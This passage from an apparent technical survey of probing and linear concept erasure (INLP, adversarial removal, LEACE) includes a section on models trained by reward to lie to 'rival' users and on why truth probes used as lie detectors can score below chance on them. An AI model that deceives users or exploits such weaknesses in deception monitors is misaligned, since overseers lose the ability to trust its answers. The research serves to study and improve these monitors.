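About 70% of the probes' advantage over the three surface measurements disappeared on new collections. Probes with a hidden layer also lost accuracy, so using a linear probe does not explain the failure. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the collections, such as topic and language, instead of a general measure of proficiency.

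This is weaker evidence than the negation experiment, because nobody knows whether the models encode proficiency. Some of the average advantage also remained, and linear regression on E5-Large scored 0.520 on new collections at its best layer, well above the baseline. Some of the drop may also come from the grades themselves. In one collection the grades came from the course the learner attended, and in another judges ranked essays in pairs, so even a perfect measure of proficiency might disagree with some of them. Still, the study shows that the score on the pooled texts overstated how well the probes could measure proficiency in general.

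### Failure with the attribute present

A probe for whether a model's answer will be true could serve as a lie detector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a game in which such a probe scores below chance on a model that lies, even though the model has neither hidden the truth nor stopped representing it.

In each trial, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give the prescribed answer, which is the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival. It replies with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 so that no letter always stands for the same answer.

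| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed answer to an ally | 0 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer to a rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest. On these trials the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe fitted to predict the prescribed answer would receive the same vectors and labels and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The researcher cannot tell from any amount of ally data which of the two the probe measures.

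They make opposite predictions on rival trials. Let s be the probe's score, and draw at random one rival trial x₁ whose true bit is 1 and another, x₀, whose true bit is 0. As a measure of truth, the probe has

AUROC(truth) = P(s(x₁) > s(x₀)).

The prescribed answer is 0 on x₁ and 1 on x₀, so when the same scores serve as a measure of the prescribed answer, the two trials swap places:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s(x₀) > s(x₁)) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

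The labels alone make the two AUROCs sum to one, so this would hold for any network. Ties don't change the sum, because each AUROC counts a tied pair as one half. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 when scored as a probe for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu obtained such a score from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, after training it with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it lied to rivals on every trial tested. At the model's last layer, linear probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials over three training runs. The true bit was still linearly readable, since probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs. Results for some of the other models follow.

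| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | AUROC, fitted on ally trials | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to lie in the prompt | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had not learned the game. They gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so that answer was false about half the time. Their probes fitted on allies still mostly tracked the truth, so perfect aliasing does not force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. The outcome depends on factors that the fitting data do not control.

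The mixed-fitted probe is more than the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign would turn 0.006 into 0.994 on rival trials, but the mixed-fitted probe is also trained to order ally trials correctly. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern, so a linear probe that gets both roles right must use another feature. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' scores on new ally trials, so the experiment does not confirm that they work for both roles.

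The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the disagreement between the labels, because mixed fitting used about 700 examples, ally fitting used about 350, and no run used equal numbers. The 1.000 result does show that a linear probe can recover the bit.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work the bit out. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. In a Gemma model told to lie to rivals, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. It could detect a stated bit by layer 4, so the delay makes direct copying less likely. But the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered correctly on only 73.3% of ally trials,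 and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on this version failed.

It is also unclear whether the models use the bit that the probe finds. Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Qwen model, a larger addition made many answers truthful on trials where the bit was 1. But the addition was the same on every trial, so it may only have made one answer more likely, and the result does not show that the model uses the bit.

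Other researchers have reported deception probes with AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused those results, but the experiments show that a below-chance score is not enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher comparing several prompts or models can either fit a new probe for each or reuse one. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals and keeping the model's weights fixed. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14 wordings. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe for each of those 14, using that wording's own ally trials.

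The frozen probe's AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across wordings. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and taken alone, the low scores might suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Two linear classifiers can therefore perform equally well on held-out data and still give nearly opposite rankings on trials where the labels differ.

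When refitted probes differ, the representation may have changed, or the fitting may have settled on another direction. A frozen probe rules out the second cause, but it can fail because the attribute now lies in a direction the probe does not measure. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on stated bits to bits that Gemma had to work out, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted results is therefore safest.

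### What the fitting data must contain

If two labels agree on every fitting example, the probe's accuracy on similar data cannot show which label it measures, so the fitting data must include cases where they disagree. In the game, the prescribed answer is the main-task label and the true bit is the attribute, so κ is 1 on ally trials and about 0.5 when ally and rival trials are equally common. For proficiency, this would require texts by beginners and advanced learners in the same language on the same topic.

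In another test, on the version with two quantities, Jayabahu fitted a probe only on prompts where the bit was 1 if the first quantity was greater. The probe could therefore predict the bit from which quantity was larger, without using the rule, and its AUROC at layer 8 was 1.000. On prompts with the opposite rule, the same probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. When the fitting data included both rules, a probe at layer 8 scored about chance, so the earlier 1.000 had come from the shortcut.

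Researchers can check the labels before fitting anything. Some deception probes learn to tell whether the prompt instructed the model to be honest or to lie, although their purpose is to detect lies. If the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest one and d₂ under the deceptive one, the instruction and the behaviour agree on a share

γ = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

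of the examples. In Jayabahu's game, Llama lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to lie, so γ was about 0.785. Gemma obeyed both instructions every time, giving γ = 1 and leaving no example that could separate lying from being told to lie. To expect 25 examples of disagreement, a researcher needs 25/(1 − γ) in total: 500 at γ = 0.95 and 2,500 at γ = 0.99. This is only a minimum, since 25 examples may be too few for a precise comparison.

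Mixed fitting requires deceptive examples with known true answers, which can be hard to get. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have none, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without such examples.

A few examples on which the labels disagree may not be enough, either. The labels disagree on some examples whenever κ is below 1, but the probes of Kumar and colleagues relied more on the main-task feature as κ rose, even when the representation contained the attribute. They also prove that when the correlation remains, a probe may use the main-task feature even if the attribute's own features suffice to classify every example correctly. Fitting the probe at κ = 0.5 removes the advantage of using the main-task feature.

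## Proofs that a probe uses other features and that removal then fails

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use main-task features it does not need for accuracy, because they allow a decision boundary further from the nearest examples. They then derive how this error damages the representation in INLP and why adversarial removal can also fail.

### The setting

Suppose that the representation consists of two blocks, h = (t, a), where t contains the main-task features and a the attribute-derived ones. The main-task label y and the attribute label z are each −1 or +1. A linear probe computes

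c(h) = w_t·t + w_a·a

and predicts the sign of the result. A clean probe uses only the attribute-derived features, so its w_t is zero.

When the probe classifies an example correctly, the example's distance from the decision boundary is z·c(h)/‖w‖. The smallest such distance in the training set is the probe's margin, and the examples at that distance are its margin points. Maximum-margin training chooses the weights with the largest margin, as a support vector machine does when it can separate the classes.

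In Lemma 3.1, Kumar and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin probe has w_t ≠ 0 under these conditions:

- Every entry of h belongs either to t or to a, and the encoder stays frozen.
- The data are centred, so the probe needs no intercept.
- The attribute-derived features suffice: some vector v gives z(v·a) > 0 for every training example.
- The task features predict the attribute at the margin: some unit vector e gives z(e·t) > 0 for every margin point of the best clean probe.

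The last condition concerns only the margin points, which can be a handful of examples, so it can hold even if the task features point the wrong way on all the others.

### Four points

An example with one task feature and one attribute feature satisfies all the conditions. The two values of the attribute are equally common, and the labels agree in 80% of cases, so κ = 0.8.

| Share of examples | Task label y | Attribute label z | (t, a) | After one INLP projection |
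|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 10% | −1 | +1 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| 40% | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 10% | +1 | −1 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The clean probe, with weights (0, 1), classifies all four points correctly. Its margin is 1, and its margin points are the two common ones, where t has the same sign as z.

To find the maximum-margin probe, scale the weights so that z·c(h) is at least 1 everywhere. The margin is then at least 1/‖w‖, so the task is to find the shortest w that satisfies

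w_t + w_a ≥ 1 (common points),

−w_t + 3w_a ≥ 1 (rare points).

The solution is (0.5, 0.5). Its length is 0.71, so the margin is 1.41. The probe gives the task feature as much weight as the attribute feature and classifies every example correctly, so its accuracy is the same as the clean probe's.

These inequalities do not depend on how common each point is. If the rare points made up half of the data, κ would be 0.5 and the maximum-margin probe would still be (0.5, 0.5). Balancing the labels removes any gain in accuracy from the task feature, but using that feature still increases the margin.

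### Why tilting the probe enlarges the margin

The proof starts from the best clean probe and tilts it slightly towards the task features. Scale the clean probe so that z(w_a·a) equals 1 at its margin points and exceeds 1 everywhere else. For a small angle θ, define

c_θ(h) = cos θ (w_a·a) + sin θ ‖w_a‖ (e·t).

The tilted probe's weight vector has the same length as the clean probe's because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so we can compare the margins by comparing z·c_θ(h) with 1.

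At the clean probe's margin points, the first term shrinks from 1 to cos θ, a loss of about θ²/2. The second term adds about θ‖w_a‖ z(e·t), which is positive by the last condition. For small θ, this gain exceeds the loss because θ² is much smaller than θ. Every other example starts above 1 and stays above it if θ is small enough. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the best clean one, so the maximum-margin probe cannot be clean.

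On the four points, the common examples have the value cos θ + sin θ, and the rare ones have the value 3 cos θ − sin θ. Both values exceed 1 for every tilt between 0° and about 53°, and they are equal at 45°, where the margin reaches 1.41. The rare points have a large enough attribute feature that tilting the probe can increase the margin by reducing their distance from the boundary and increasing that of the common points.

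### What INLP does with a tilted probe

Theorem 3.2 follows the error through INLP. Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, with parts ŵ_t and ŵ_a, and let s = ŵ_t·t + ŵ_a·a. The projection replaces the two blocks by

t′ = t − s ŵ_t and a′ = a − s ŵ_a.

Since s contains both t and a, each new block depends on both old ones. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and add that later rounds can't undo it, because a projection has no inverse. But a projection that removes exactly the attribute has no inverse either, so the harm comes from the tilted direction rather than the missing inverse.

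For the probe (0.5, 0.5), the formulas reduce to t′ = (t − a)/2 and a′ = (a − t)/2. The projection sends both common points to (0, 0), although their task labels differ. Even a classifier retrained after the projection can only guess on these points, which make up 80% of the examples, so it gets at most 40% + 20% = 60% of the task labels right. Before the projection, the sign of t predicted every task label correctly.

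The attribute also remains encoded after the removal. For the rare points, a′ still has the same sign as z, and t′ has the opposite sign. A new probe can therefore classify the attribute correctly in 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The projection also makes a fair classifier unfair. Suppose the main classifier outputs the sign of the task coordinate, so it doesn't use the attribute. Before the projection, it gives the label +1 to two new examples, (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have the same task feature and opposite attribute features. After the projection, their task coordinates are −1 and 2, so it gives them different labels. Amnesic probing would also be misleading here, because the fall in accuracy from 100% to 60% would suggest that the classifier had been using the attribute.

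INLP runs a second round because the new probe beats guessing. All the remaining vectors lie on one line, so projecting out the new direction sends every example to (0, 0).

Theorem 3.2 covers this collapse in general. Each round shortens every vector that has some component along the new probe's direction, unless that direction is a combination of earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues infer that the vectors eventually shrink to zero. A length can keep falling without reaching zero, but if each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, a vector with d entries will be zero after d rounds. In practice, vectors have hundreds of entries, so whether the task features survive depends on when INLP's stopping rule ends the process.

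The theorem also covers the case where the probe uses only the task features, so that w_a = 0. The first projection would then damage t and leave a untouched, which is the opposite of its purpose. Kumar and colleagues call this case "very unlikely". Under their conditions it is impossible for a maximum-margin probe, though it could occur with a probe trained by some other rule. The impossibility follows from their proof of the lemma with the roles of t and a swapped. The attribute-derived features separate all the examples, so tilting a task-only probe towards them always enlarges its margin.

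### Adversarial removal

Theorem 3.3 concerns adversarial training, where the encoder learns to support the main task and defeat the adversary. Kumar and colleagues freeze h = (t, a) and train a linear layer on top of it. In the proof, this layer's output reduces to a single number ζ. The main classifier predicts y from the sign of ζ, and the adversary predicts z from the sign of βζ, where β is its only weight.

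The desired encoder makes ζ depend only on t. But a version of Lemma 3.1, with t and a exchanged, also applies to the main classifier. If the attribute-derived features predict the task label at the clean main classifier's margin points, an encoder that also uses a has a larger main-task margin.

The four points above don't satisfy this condition, because all of them have a task feature of size 1 and the rare ones contradict the correlation. Suppose instead that task label +1 has (1, 1) in 80% of cases and (3, −1) in 20%, that task label −1 has the negatives, and that the attribute label is the sign of a. Compare two encoders whose weights have length 1:

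| | Desired encoder, ζ = t | Other encoder, ζ = 0.8t + 0.6a |
|---|---|---|
| ζ for (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| ζ for (3, −1) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Main-task margin | 1 | 1.4 |
| Adversary's accuracy, β > 0 | 80% | 80% |
| ζ for (1, −1), the first point with its attribute flipped | 1 | 0.2 |

Both encoders classify the main task perfectly, so ζ has the same sign under both for every training example. The adversary uses only that sign, so it makes the same predictions for both encoders. We therefore cannot tell from its accuracy that the second encoder uses the attribute, and the main-task objective favours that encoder.

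The first part of the theorem generalises this example. The second part concerns the combined objective, which rewards a large margin for the main task and a small one for the adversary. Kumar and colleagues show that the desired encoder is not an equilibrium, because tilting it slightly towards the attribute improves the objective. This result needs two further assumptions. First, the labels y and z must agree at the clean main classifier's margin points. Second, the strength with which the attribute-derived features predict the task label at those points must exceed |β| times the strength with which they predict the attribute at the adversary's margin points. In the example, the second assumption means |β| < 1. Training determines β, so we can't tell from the data alone whether this assumption holds.

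Equal accuracy also depends on restricting the adversary to ζ. Kumar and colleagues justify the restriction by noting that the main classifier ignores everything else in the layer's output. In Elazar and Goldberg's procedure, however, the adversary receives the whole vector, so its accuracy might differ between the two encoders. The theorem shows that the objective pushes the encoder away from the desired solution and that the adversary's accuracy may not reveal this. It doesn't determine where training ends or how much of the attribute is left by then.

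### Whether the maximum margin matters

Lemma 3.1 generalises a result about image classifiers. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels relies on grass and sand even if the animal's shape determines the answer. Earlier explanations assumed that the shape was an imperfect guide, or that the background was easier to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues ruled out both explanations by studying tasks that a linear classifier could solve without error using only the reliable feature.

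Their simplest dataset shows that correlation alone does not make a maximum-margin classifier use the task feature. In the notation used here, attribute +1 has (1, 1) in 80% of cases and (−1, 1) in 20%, and attribute −1 has the negatives of these points. The weights must satisfy w_t + w_a ≥ 1 and −w_t + w_a ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives w_a ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (0, 1), the clean probe. The correlation is as strong as in the four-point example, but the rare points are now at a distance of 1 instead of 3. This makes them margin points too, and their task feature has the opposite sign to the attribute.

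Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds generally when a is a single number. In that case, the maximum-margin probe uses the task features if and only if those features separate the clean probe's margin points. Adding a single training example at (−1, 1) to the four-point example would therefore make its probe clean.

Ordinary logistic regression behaves differently, because it reaches the maximum-margin direction only after infinitely long training. If training on the square dataset starts with zero weights, the first step of gradient descent moves along the average of z·h, which is (0.6, 1), so the probe uses the task feature from the start. As training continues, w_a grows without limit, while w_t approaches

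½ ln(κ / (1 − κ)),

or 0.69 at κ = 0.8. The task feature's relative weight shrinks, but it is positive whenever training stops. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because it prevents w_a from growing large enough to make w_t negligible.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the two causes geometric and statistical skew. Geometric skew tilts the maximum-margin classifier, and statistical skew tilts a classifier trained for a finite time. They show that in their easy tasks, a linear classifier ignores the unreliable feature if neither skew is present. The maximum-margin assumption does not create the problem, since on the square dataset a realistic logistic regression uses the unreliable feature even though the maximum-margin probe does not. At κ = 0.5 the formula gives zero, so balancing the labels helps on this dataset, unlike in the four-point example.

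The effect also occurs with real images. Nagarajan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and computed enough random features from each image for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. They then added one more feature, a stand-in for background colour, that agreed with the class in 50% to 100% of training examples and never at test time. The test accuracy of a maximum-margin classifier fell steadily as the agreement in training rose, although the digit features alone were always enough to separate the training data.

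### When even a clean probe is not enough

If the probe is the maximum-margin one, INLP's first round on the square dataset correctly deletes a. This leaves the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the main task remains perfectly predictable. But t has the same sign as z in 80% of cases, so a new linear probe predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy. Since this is better than guessing, INLP runs another round and deletes t.

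Improving the probe cannot prevent this. If the task feature itself predicts the attribute, some linear probe can still predict the attribute from any representation that keeps that feature.

For fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted each round's probe within a single main-task class, which avoids the conflict in these examples. In the four-point example, the points with task label +1 are (1, 1) and (1, −3). Both have the same task feature value, so a maximum-margin probe with an intercept puts all its weight on a. The projection then removes a. The attribute can no longer be predicted within either task class, so INLP stops with t intact. Lemma 3.1 does not apply, because examples from a single class are not centred and the probe has an intercept. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea to train a clean probe for comparison.

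The variant leaves the attribute 80% predictable across the whole dataset, so whether it succeeds depends on the purpose of the removal. Real task features also vary within a class, and if that variation correlates with the attribute, the probe can still use those features.

### The remaining assumptions

The assumption of a frozen encoder is harmless for INLP, which edits the vectors of an already trained network, but it is a serious restriction for adversarial removal, which is meant to change the encoder. A deep encoder could create new features instead of reweighting old ones, and Theorem 3.3 does not cover that case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that modern networks are not trained for a maximum margin and may violate the other assumptions. They rely on experiments with RoBERTa and other encoders to show that the failures occur without these restrictions.

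The separation of h into t and a is less artificial than it seems, because rotating the whole space changes neither the margins nor the effect of a projection. Individual entries may therefore mix the two kinds of feature, as long as the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If the subspaces are not perpendicular, even deleting the correct attribute direction changes the task features. Kumar and colleagues chose separate features as the most favourable case for the probe, which seems right for INLP.

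The theory does not estimate how much damage to expect. Lemma 3.1 establishes only that w_t is not zero, so the weight could be negligible. But even a small weight can do a lot of harm. If the task feature in the four-point example were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the maximum-margin direction would be proportional to (0.1, 1), less than 6° from the clean one. The common points lie along that direction, so the projection would still send them to (0, 0) and task accuracy would still fall to 60%. This happens because the common points differ in only one direction. A real representation has hundreds of dimensions and may carry task information in many of them, so a single tilted projection could do little damage.

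Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any other removal method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways, but their theorems cover only INLP and adversarial removal. Mean projection trains no probe, so the conjecture doesn't strictly include it. However, its direction can also have a task component, as in the four-point example, where the difference between the class means is (1.2, 2.8).

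### Ravfogel's reply

Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of INLP, commented on the theory on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that INLP relies on correlation rather than causation, and said that he and his co-authors had already acknowledged this. He wrote that it was "certainly true that such constructions exist", but that the methods were effective in practice and that researchers could try to measure how robust the removed directions are.

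Whether this answers the theorems depends on what "effective" means. Nobody disputes that INLP can make linear probes fail, but the theorems concern what else INLP removes, and a failed probe is no evidence about that. Ravfogel is right, however, that constructed examples cannot show how often serious damage occurs in real networks.

The discussion was mainly about why INLP has to project out so many directions. Ravfogel doubted that the work of Kumar and colleagues explains this, noting that INLP needs many projections even on the data used to train its probes. The four-point example supports his doubt, because INLP needs a second round whether the first probe is tilted or clean, and the attribute is more predictable after the clean projection (80%) than after the tilted one (60%).

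His own explanation is that the best direction for predicting an attribute need not be the best one to delete. Keeping only the component along w would leave the probe's accuracy unchanged, but a new probe may still predict the attribute well from the discarded part. Ravfogel and his co-authors had tried to prove that INLP's choice was optimal and found that for classification it is not. For some other objectives, such as reducing the variance that a subspace explains, they proved that the best direction to keep is also the best to delete. The failed proof led them to RLACE, which removes only one direction in the case discussed here.

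Haghighatkhah and colleagues illustrate the difference with two datasets whose classes have the same outlines, so a support vector machine finds the same direction in both. Deleting that direction mixes the classes well when the points fill the outlines evenly, but when the points cluster unevenly, a new linear classifier can still separate most of them. In general, the deletion guarantees only that a linear classifier will misclassify at least one example, which is a much weaker guarantee than linear guardedness.

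Haghighatkhah and colleagues also compared the effects of INLP and a single mean projection on the GloVe vectors. INLP improved agreement with human judgements of word similarity more, and it further reduced some measures of biased word associations. They obtained the same improvements by following the mean projection with projections along random directions, so these side effects of INLP's many rounds need not have anything to do with gender.

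## Proofs of what linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves

INLP trains one probe after another, and its only sign of success is that the latest probe fails. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces this test with the condition that the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if this condition holds. *LEACE* also derives the smallest edit that meets it. Because the condition concerns only averages, the edited vectors can still differ in other ways that reveal the attribute.

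### Linear guardedness and equal class means

A linear predictor gives each example the score b + w·h, where h is the example's representation. If w = 0, the predictor ignores h and gives every example the same score, which can at best reflect how common the attribute is. A representation linearly guards the attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. The log loss of logistic regression, squared error and the hinge loss of a support vector machine are all convex, but the error rate is not.

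Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means. Equal means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. If every class has the same mean vector μ, then any linear predictor's average loss within each class is at least the loss at its average score, b + w·μ. This score is the same for all classes, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

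For the other direction, let z be 0 or 1, let p be the share of examples with z = 1, and use the log loss. The best constant predictor gives every example the probability p. If the representation linearly guards the attribute, no change in w can improve on this predictor, so the gradient of the expected loss with respect to w must be zero at w = 0. That gradient is

E[(p − z)h] = −Cov(h, z),

so the representation has zero covariance with the attribute. And since

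Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means, zero covariance amounts to equal class means. With more than two classes, the same argument works with a separate 0/1 label for each class.

Mean projection therefore also achieves linear guardedness, so on the data used to compute the means, no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess.

### Deriving the LEACE formula

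An edit of the form Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a vector, changes the vector h's covariance with the attribute z from g = Cov(h, z) to Pg. It therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pg = 0. This condition requires P to remove the direction g but doesn't otherwise restrict the edit, so even sending every vector to zero would satisfy it. Among edits of this form, LEACE satisfies the condition with the smallest mean squared change.

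For an attribute with two values, a short argument gives the formula. Assume that h has mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. The least-squares prediction of the attribute from h is, apart from a constant,

ẑ = gᵀΣ⁻¹h.

For any weights u, Cov(u·h, ẑ) = uᵀΣΣ⁻¹g = u·g = Cov(u·h, z). A linear score is therefore uncorrelated with the attribute exactly when it is uncorrelated with ẑ. Each entry of the edited vector is a linear score of this kind, so for each original entry hᵢ we need the closest linear score that is uncorrelated with ẑ. Regression provides it: predict hᵢ from ẑ and keep the residual. Since Cov(hᵢ, ẑ) = gᵢ and ẑ has variance gᵀΣ⁻¹g, the result for the whole vector is

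r(h) = h − g (gᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g).

If h has a mean μ other than zero, h − μ replaces h in the fraction.

Belrose and colleagues write the general formula, for any number of classes, as

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

Here W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated, Q extracts the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. They prove that this edit is the smallest under every squared distance defined by an inner product, so one doesn't have to choose how to weight the directions.

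LEACE needs no trained probe because the formula contains only means and covariances, which a program can compute in one pass through the data, with no random starting point or stopping rule. The score ẑ is itself a linear predictor of the attribute, but LEACE uses it only to set how far each point moves along g. INLP instead moves points along the weight vector of its probe, the choice that Ravfogel and his co-authors had tried and failed to prove optimal.

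For an attribute with k classes, g becomes a matrix with one column per class. Each example belongs to exactly one class, so its k labels sum to one and the columns of the matrix sum to zero. At most k − 1 columns are linearly independent, so LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier still predicted the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

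The projection is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points onto a subspace in a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Belrose and colleagues use a vector with two entries to show why this helps. The first entry, x₁, and the attribute, z, are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The second entry is x₂ = x₁ + z, so only x₂ covaries with the attribute. An orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which keeps the part of x₂ unrelated to the attribute and reduces the mean squared change to 1.

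An oblique projection can also lengthen vectors, unlike an orthogonal one. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of language models, some models' vectors grew uncontrollably at certain layers. They solved this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever the edit would have increased the total variance. The mixture still satisfies Pg = 0, so it keeps the guarantee.

### LEACE on the four points

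In the four-point example, where one INLP projection sent 80% of the examples to the origin, the labels are −1 and +1 and the vectors already have mean zero. The covariance with the attribute is g = (0.6, 1.4), and

Σ = [1, 0.2; 0.2, 2.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This gives Σ⁻¹g = (0.5, 0.5) and gᵀΣ⁻¹g = 1, so the edit is

r(t, a) = (t, a) − (0.6, 1.4)(0.5t + 0.5a).

| Share of examples | Task label y | Attribute label z | Before | After LEACE |
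|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| 10% | −1 | +1 | (−1, 3) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| 40% | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| 10% | +1 | −1 | (1, −3) | (1.6, −1.6) |

The mean for z = +1 is now 0.8 × (0.4, −0.4) + 0.2 × (−1.6, 1.6) = (0, 0), and the mean for z = −1 is also (0, 0) by symmetry. A linear probe fitted to these points has zero weights and gives every example a probability of 50%.

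In this example, LEACE and INLP both move the points onto the line a = −t and differ only in the direction they move them. INLP moves them along (1, 1), which merges the two common points. LEACE moves them along (0.6, 1.4), which keeps the two common points apart, and the sign of the task coordinate still gives every task label correctly.

The attribute z can also still be recovered from the edited task coordinate. The coordinate's sign alone predicts z correctly in 80% of cases, the same accuracy as the task label. Its sign and size together always predict z correctly, because z has the same sign as the coordinate when the size is 0.4 and the opposite sign when the size is 1.6.

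The 80% accuracy is consistent with the guarantee, even though it comes from a linear score with a threshold, because a convex loss depends on how far each example is on the wrong side and accuracy does not. Increasing the weight on the task coordinate helps a little on each of the 80% of examples at distance 0.4 and hurts four times as much on each of the 20% at distance 1.6. These effects cancel exactly, so the best weight is zero. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which a model that gives the correct label a probability barely above one half has almost the same log loss as a coin toss but 100% accuracy.

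The distinction matters for fairness because a decision usually depends on whether a score passes a threshold. Belrose and colleagues show that linear guardedness is also equivalent to a form of statistical parity in which every linear score has the same average in each group, but equal averages do not make the decisions equal. In the example, the task coordinate averages zero in both groups, but its sign gives the label +1 to 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

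### New data and nonlinear readers

The proofs hold for the distribution used to compute the means and covariances. In practice this is a finite sample, so the class means coincide on that sample and only approximately on other data. A probe trained and tested on the sample used to fit the edit will be at chance by construction, so it cannot show whether the edit works on new data.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate the size of the remaining difference. Suppose the vectors have d entries with variance of about 1 and no correlations within each class, and the fitting sample has n examples, a share p of them with the attribute. The estimated direction is then slightly wrong, and if the original difference between the class means was large compared with the estimation error, the squared distance left between them is about

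(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)).

This expression depends only on the number of entries in each vector and the amount of data, not on the strength of the original signal. With 768 entries, 10,000 balanced examples and normally distributed classes, a linear score along the remaining difference would have an AUROC of about 0.65. With 100,000 examples, it would be about 0.55. He and colleagues treat such values as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker would also have to estimate the remaining direction from data.

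More data does not make linear erasure effective against nonlinear classifiers. The rule that used the size of the task coordinate recovered the attribute perfectly from points whose class means were equal, and a small network could learn that rule. Belrose and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no tractable method can stop a general nonlinear adversary without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors might contain the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it would be at least as hard as finding it. Nonlinear recovery also happens with real data, as when a small network recovered gender from GloVe vectors after linear removal.

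### Downstream classifiers with several classes

People who use only linear classifiers on the vectors can still train one classifier on the output of another. For example, someone might train a linear classifier to predict profession from gender-erased vectors and publish only the predicted professions. Earlier work on INLP and amnesic probing had assumed that such predictions could not reveal gender, because a linear layer cannot recover information that linear classifiers cannot find.

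Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove a version of this for a first classifier with two possible outputs. Their theorem concerns simplified logistic models that compare a linear score with a threshold and then assign one of two fixed probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. If no such model can extract more than a small amount ε of information about a binary attribute from the vectors, none can extract more than ε from the first classifier's output. The proof works because thresholding a linear score and then relabelling the two outcomes gives another thresholded linear score. The second classifier therefore can't extract any information that a single classifier couldn't extract from the vectors.

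Equal class means do not guarantee that the theorem's assumption holds. After LEACE, the classes in the four-point example have equal means, but a thresholded score still predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy, so the theorem does not apply with a small ε. A binary task classifier that reports only the sign of the task coordinate reveals the attribute 80% of the time.

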